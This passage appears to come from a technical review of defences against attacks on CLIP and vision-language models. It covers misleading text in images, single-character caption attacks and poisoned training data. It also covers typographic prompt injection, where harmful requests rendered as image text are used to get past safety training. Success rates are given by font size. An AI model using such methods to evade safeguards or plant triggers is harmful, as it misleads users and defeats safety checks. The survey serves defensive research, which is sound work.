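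The CircuitBreaker experiments used ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP, and didn't test a typographic defence. CircuitBreaker also requires control of the model's weights, whereas a typographic attacker changes the picture. It would matter if someone published an altered copy of CLIP and a user then searched that copy for text-reading heads.

Dyslexify has some protection against this, because decoy heads at the top of the ranking would fail its test on attacked pictures. Enough decoys in a row could still end the search early, but the user would see that accuracy had barely improved. A label-free method that suppresses every head above a threshold has no such check, so its user would need to test the finished defence on at least a few labelled attacks.

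### Pruning without a target

Removing parts of a network doesn't generally protect it. *AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested ordinary parameter pruning as a defense against its own attack. This kind of pruning removes weights that seem redundant, regardless of what they do.

The attack is a small patch of computed noise in the bottom-right corner of the picture. A generator network learns to produce a single patch that moves the embeddings of many pictures away from their original positions and from their captions. The attacker needs a copy of CLIP but doesn't need to know how the user will apply the model. In one test on the ResNet50 version, the patch lowered mean average precision, a measure of how well a search ranks the right results, by 67 points when pictures were used to search for text and by 58.5 points when text was used to search for pictures.

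Zhou and colleagues reasoned that the patch depends on the exact weights it was made for, so pruning might disrupt it. They pruned CLIP's ResNet50 and measured retrieval on two datasets, but no setting both resisted the attack well and kept normal accuracy.

This is weak evidence about circuit removal, because both the attack and the defence are different. The attack uses a patch of computed noise instead of a word, and it aims for any wrong answer rather than a particular one. The defence is ordinary pruning, which tries to leave a network's behaviour unchanged and so should preserve most of CLIP's ability to read, whereas circuit removal deliberately takes that ability away. A user also can't assume that removing text-reading heads will stop such a patch, unless tests show that the patch works through those heads.

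## Large vision-language models and attacks on the text encoder

A large vision-language model answers questions about a picture in ordinary language. It usually consists of an image encoder, a small network that converts the encoder's output, and a language model that processes the result together with the question. The image encoder is often a version of CLIP, but in many cases a defence built for CLIP can't protect the larger model without changes, because the two systems use different parts of the encoder's output.

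### The word is still in the patches

CLIP classifies an image from the class token alone. Many large vision-language models have no class token and pass all the patch tokens to their language model instead. The language model's attention heads can pick up a word on a sticky note directly from the patches that show the note, so information about the word doesn't have to reach a particular position first.

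Dyslexify does not block that route, because Hufe and colleagues silence the circuit's heads only at the class token. A patch token can change only indirectly, when a later head copies information to it from the altered class token. If a note covers six of 196 patches, a language model attached to the defended encoder still receives those six patch tokens with most or all of their original information.

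Attention reweighting has the same limitation because it also acts only at the class token, with or without the gate that Liu and colleagues added in their label-free paper.

Silencing the heads at every position goes further, but it can't stop the shapes of the letters from entering the patch tokens, because they come directly from the pixels before any head runs. Heads in the image encoder may help combine letters from neighbouring patches into a word, so removing them could make the word harder to recover, though the language model might do some of the combining itself. A model that uses all the patches has no equivalent of CLIP's class token, a bottleneck that a defence can block.

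### Removing heads from seven vision-language models

In their training-free paper of July 2026, Liu and colleagues tried full zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero at every position, on seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 families. They ranked the heads with random directions, as they had for CLIP, but needed a substitute for the class token and used the first patch token, which covers the top-left corner of the image. Vision transformers tend to reuse patches with little content to store information about the whole image, and Liu and colleagues thought a corner patch was likely to be used this way.

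The test was RIO-Bench, which Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Read or Ignore?*. They designed it because a model sometimes needs the text in a picture and sometimes has to ignore it. A driving system, for example, has to recognise pedestrians and also read traffic signs. Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about objects in pictures with misleading text, where ignoring the text is always right. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three levels of difficulty.

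| Model | No defence | Heads removed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.95 | 63.92 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.11 | 71.69 | +1.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 64.98 | 66.11 | +1.13 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.24 | 58.47 | +0.23 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.07 | 53.08 | +0.01 |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.35 | 46.07 | +1.73 |
| Gemma3-12B | 48.24 | 49.78 | +1.53 |

Removing the heads raised accuracy by about one point on average. Removing heads chosen the same way had raised CLIP's accuracy on RTA-100 by 12 to 23 points. The effect on Qwen3-VL and Gemma3 is probably real, because accuracy rose at every level of difficulty in all five models. Removing the heads made almost no difference in the two InternVL3.5 models.

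It's hard to tell how much of the accuracy lost to the misleading text these gains recover, because Liu and colleagues don't give each model's accuracy on the same questions without that text. They also don't report removing random heads from these models, so part of the small gain might not depend on which heads they chose.

On the unattacked part of RIO-Bench, accuracy changed by a negligible −0.3 to +0.6 points. However, Liu and colleagues don't report separate accuracy for questions that require reading, so a loss on those questions could go unnoticed in the average, as it does in CLIP's clean accuracy. Using the whole benchmark, Waseda and colleagues found that neither strong vision-language models nor existing defences combined resistance to misleading text with the ability to read. They propose training a model to determine when text is relevant, which silencing a fixed set of heads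 can't achieve.

### Replacing the words in the picture

*QuISE*, by Lu, Yin and Huang, describes a defence that edits the image before the model processes it. The edit changes the pixels, so it affects every patch token, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

The researchers first tested which edits help by asking two models the same question about each edited version of 600 pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy was 57.1% on the attacked pictures and 88.9% on the originals. Changing only the text's appearance, such as by using a new font or blurring it slightly, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Deleting the text or changing its meaning raised it to 86.6%.

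Deletion would also destroy text that the user is asking about, so QuISE uses a more careful procedure:

1. The vision-language model lists the text in the picture, and a text detector finds where it is.
2. The model picks out the text that might influence its answer to the question.
3. QuISE makes two edited pictures, replacing that text with a different word in each. Both words have to be irrelevant to the question and to the picture.
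4. If the model gives the same valid answer for both edited pictures, QuISE uses it. Otherwise it keeps the model's answer for the original picture.

Suppose a pen has a note on it with the word "fork", and the user asks what the object is. QuISE might replace "fork" with "theory" in one copy of the picture and "method" in the other. If the model answers "pen" both times, QuISE accepts that answer. If the user had instead asked which word is on the note, the two answers would probably be "theory" and "method", which disagree, so QuISE would return the original answer, "fork".

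Lu, Yin and Huang tested this on 8,558 attacked pictures from three collections, including SCAM. The last column of the table shows the share of errors caused by the attack that QuISE corrected. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | With QuISE | Attack errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8 | 78.0 | 73.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2 | 63.4 | 70.3 |
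| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 85.8 | 67.9 |

Over half of the attacked pictures come from one collection, in which a vision-language model generated the misleading text. These attacks were unusually effective, and without a defence Qwen2.5-VL classified only 17.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 89.7% of SCAM's pictures with handwritten notes. The overall figures therefore mostly reflect this one kind of attack.

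Both studies tested InternVL3.5-8B. Removing heads raised its accuracy on RIO-Bench from 58.2% to 58.5%. On SceneTAP, a collection where the misleading text fits naturally into the scene, QuISE raised the model's accuracy from 59.3% to 87.3%. The questions and attacks differ, so these gains aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough that editing the picture looks much more promising for this model.

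QuISE also reduces the model's ability to read text. On two sets of questions about text in unattacked pictures, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its original score. It would have kept only about 40% if QuISE had accepted the answer from a single edited picture instead of requiring the answers from two to agree. QuISE can still fail if the model gives the same wrong answer to both edited pictures, for example by guessing from the surroundings. On clean pictures of aircraft, food and everyday objects, where the questions didn't depend on text, QuISE turned no correct answer into a wrong one in 9,006 tries.

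The researchers also compare QuISE with Dyslexify and conclude that QuISE corrects more errors. Dyslexify corrected 57.9% of the attack errors on a Base-size OpenCLIP model, while QuISE ran on much larger vision-language models, so the comparison doesn't show which would work better on the same model. Dyslexify can't run on GPT-4.1-mini without access to its attention heads. QuISE has a practical drawback too, since it needs several extra calls to the model and separate programs to find, erase and redraw the text.

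### Small text and embedding distance

Text in an image can also act as an instruction. In typographic prompt injection, the attacker writes a request in an image and asks the model to follow it, hoping to get past safety training or filters designed for ordinary text. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, measured how the attack's success depends on text size. They rendered 1,000 harmful requests in twelve font sizes, as black text on white images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

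Here an attack succeeds if GPT-4o judges that the model complied with the request, rather than if the model classifies an object by the attacker's word. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the sizes, and its last row gives the rate for the same requests typed as ordinary prompts.

| Text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
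| 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 28 pixels | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| Ordinary prompt | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

Attack success rises steeply between 6 and 10 pixels, where the text becomes legible, and then levels off. A defence tested only on tiny text could therefore look more effective than it is.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also measured how close each image's embedding was to the embedding of the same request as text. They used two separate embedding models, since the internals of most of the tested models weren't available. For embeddings $x$ and $y$ of length 1, the distance is

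$$d = \lVert x-y\rVert = \sqrt{2-2\,x\cdot y}.$$

With JinaCLIP, a CLIP-like model, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, equivalent to cosine similarity rising from about 0.20 to 0.41. Across the twelve sizes, the correlation between distance and success was between −0.71 and −0.80 for the four target models, and it was stronger with the other embedding model.

These correlations depend heavily on the two smallest sizes, 6 and 8 pixels. When we leave them out and recalculate from the published averages, the correlation with JinaCLIP's distance is about −0.6 for Qwen3-VL, weak for GPT-4o and Mistral, and about +0.8 for Claude. Distance also doesn't predict which requests succeed. Of the four kinds of request, the one with the smallest average distance never succeeded against GPT-4o in image form, while another with a larger distance succeeded 38.4% of the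 time.

The distance seems to measure mainly whether the text is legible. Heavy blurring fits this explanation, because it raised the distance from 1.110 to 1.244 and cut the attacks' success rate against Claude from 18.0% to 0.7%. A defence that makes text in an image less similar to the same text as a caption might weaken such attacks by making the words harder to recover. But whether a model follows an instruction it can read depends on other things, including its safety training. Balakrishnan and colleagues didn't remove any heads, so their experiment doesn't test whether doing so would work as a defence.

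### Changing a letter in the caption

Text-encoder attacks are a bigger threat to image search and image generators than to ordinary zero-shot classification, because an attacker can type the search query or prompt directly. In zero-shot classification, the user writes the captions and an attacker rarely has access to them.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that change a few characters. It limits the attacker by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. With a limit of $k=1$, the attacker can insert, delete or replace one character.

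Changing one character can change a word's meaning, as when "dog" becomes "dig". To prevent this, the researchers used a rule from earlier work that the change may not create another English word. The rule forbids "dig" but allows "dqg", which most people would recognise as a typing error. They left out attacks that replace whole words because these often change the meaning, as 56.5% of them did in one earlier study.

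A typing error can have a large effect because CLIP's text encoder receives tokens rather than letters. A common word like "dog" is usually a single token. The misspelling "dqg" becomes one or more different tokens, so the encoder starts from different vectors.

The example below uses embeddings of only two numbers, all invented. A photograph of a dog has the embedding $x=(1,0)$.

| Caption | Embedding | Similarity to the photograph |
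|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a cat" | (0.70, 0.71) | 0.70 |
| "a photo of a dog" | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 |
| "a photo of a dqg" | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 |

With the original captions, the photograph's similarity is 0.80 to the dog caption and 0.70 to the cat caption, so CLIP picks "dog". The changed letter moves the dog caption's embedding and lowers its similarity to 0.60, so CLIP picks "cat" instead. The photograph and its embedding do not change.

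### Training the text encoder to tolerate the change

Abad Rocamora and colleagues' defence, LEAF, fine-tunes the text encoder so that an altered caption ends up close to the original caption's embedding. Write $f_0$ for the original encoder, $f_\theta$ for the one in training, and $d_{\text{Lev}}$ for Levenshtein distance. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \max_{\substack{d_{\text{Lev}}(S_i,S_i')\le k \\ S_i' \in \mathcal{C}(S_i)}} \lVert f_0(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\rVert^2,$$

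where $S_i$ is a caption, $S_i'$ an altered version, and $\mathcal{C}(S_i)$ the set of versions that contain no new English word. The maximum picks the allowed change that does the most damage, and training reduces that damage. In the example, the squared distance between the dog caption's two embeddings is $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$. If training moved the altered caption to (0.78, 0.63), the squared distance would fall to about 0.001 and "dog" would win again with a similarity of 0.78.

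Trying every possible change would take too long, so LEAF tries 50 random positions in the caption, keeps the most damaging one, and then tries 50 random characters there.

The rule about new words also matters in training. Without it, the encoder would learn to give "dog" and "dig" similar embeddings. When the researchers left the rule out, the Large model's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was 65.5%, compared with 72.6% for the finished model.

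They tested the encoders on AG-News, where the model has to identify the topic of a news item. The attacker could change one character, even if this created a new word. They also combined LEAF with FARE, an earlier method that fine-tunes the image encoder to resist tiny changes to pixels. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with the attack on the text.

| Encoder fine-tuned | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-g/14 |
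|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 74.4 → 44.7 | 71.1 → 37.6 | 67.3 → 35.8 |
| Image only | 78.7 → 44.5 | 70.7 → 37.5 | 66.4 → 32.9 |
| Text only | 73.9 → 60.1 | 71.1 → 50.2 | 67.3 → 47.4 |
| Both | 78.0 → 63.2 | 72.3 → 53.3 | 66.7 → 46.3 |

Single-character attacks lowered the original models' accuracy by about 30 points or more. Fine-tuning the text encoder cut that loss by roughly half in the Large model and by over a third in ViT-H and ViT-g. Paired with the original image encoder, the fine-tuned text encoder lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures by 3.0 points in the Large model, 0.2 in ViT-H and 1.5 in ViT-g.

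Image search showed a similar improvement. The researchers altered captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, to make them more similar to an unrelated text. Before fine-tuning, the Large model ranked the right picture first for 49.1% of unaltered captions and 30.7% of those with two changed characters. Fine-tuning both encoders changed these figures to 48.7% and 40.2%. Filters that use CLIP to find unwanted images could have the same weakness, since an altered query might miss some of them.

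Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test attacks that change the picture and the caption together. FARE trains against small pixel changes, so these results don't show that a model with both encoders fine-tuned would resist a sticky note with a misleading word on it.

### Why removing image-encoder heads doesn't repair a caption

The outputs of CLIP's two encoders meet only in the similarity score. Let $y$ be a caption's original embedding, $y'$ its embedding after the attack, and $x'$ the image embedding after circuit removal. The score is

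$$x'\cdot y' = x'\cdot y + x'\cdot(y'-y).$$

Removing heads from the image encoder changes $x'$ but not $y'-y$, the displacement caused by the altered letter. Suppose removal moves the example photograph's embedding from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.20). The altered dog caption now scores 0.75, still below the cat caption's 0.83. A different change to the image embedding might happen to reverse the result for one picture, but it wouldn't restore the caption's embedding, and the altered caption would still affect every other picture.

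The AG-News results support this. Fine-tuning only the image encoder raised the Large model's accuracy on unaltered news items from 74.4% to 78.7%, so the image encoder does influence the answers in this test. But accuracy under attack barely changed, from 44.7% to 44.5%.

The same operations could in principle remove a circuit from the text encoder instead, because it is also a transformer with attention heads. Two brief literature searches found no experiment that did this. The nearest match, *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025), removes heads from the image encoder to improve ordinary image search. In a Base-size model with 144 heads, each tested separately, removing a single head could raise mean recall by up to 1.2%, but the experiment didn't involve attacks on captions.

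It is also unclear which circuit in the text encoder to remove. CLIP can usually recognise an object without reading the text in the picture, so a defender can give up some of its ability to read that text, but the text encoder's only function is to read the caption. Heads that respond to a misspelt word may also be needed for rare words and names, so silencing them could do more harm than the attack. LEAF avoids this problem by training the encoder to give the misspelt caption nearly the same embedding as the correct one.

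### Altered captions in the training data

An attacker can also add misleading captions to the web data that developers use to train CLIP. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), such captions made models associate a chosen image with the wrong class in up to 95.83% of attempts. In a second type of attack, a trigger phrase in a search query brought up an image from the attacker's chosen class as the first result up to 98.68% of the time. Three existing defences against poisoned training data failed to stop the attacks.

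In these attacks, the model has learned a wrong association, and the image need not contain any text. It is therefore not obvious how removing the heads that read text in images would undo that association.
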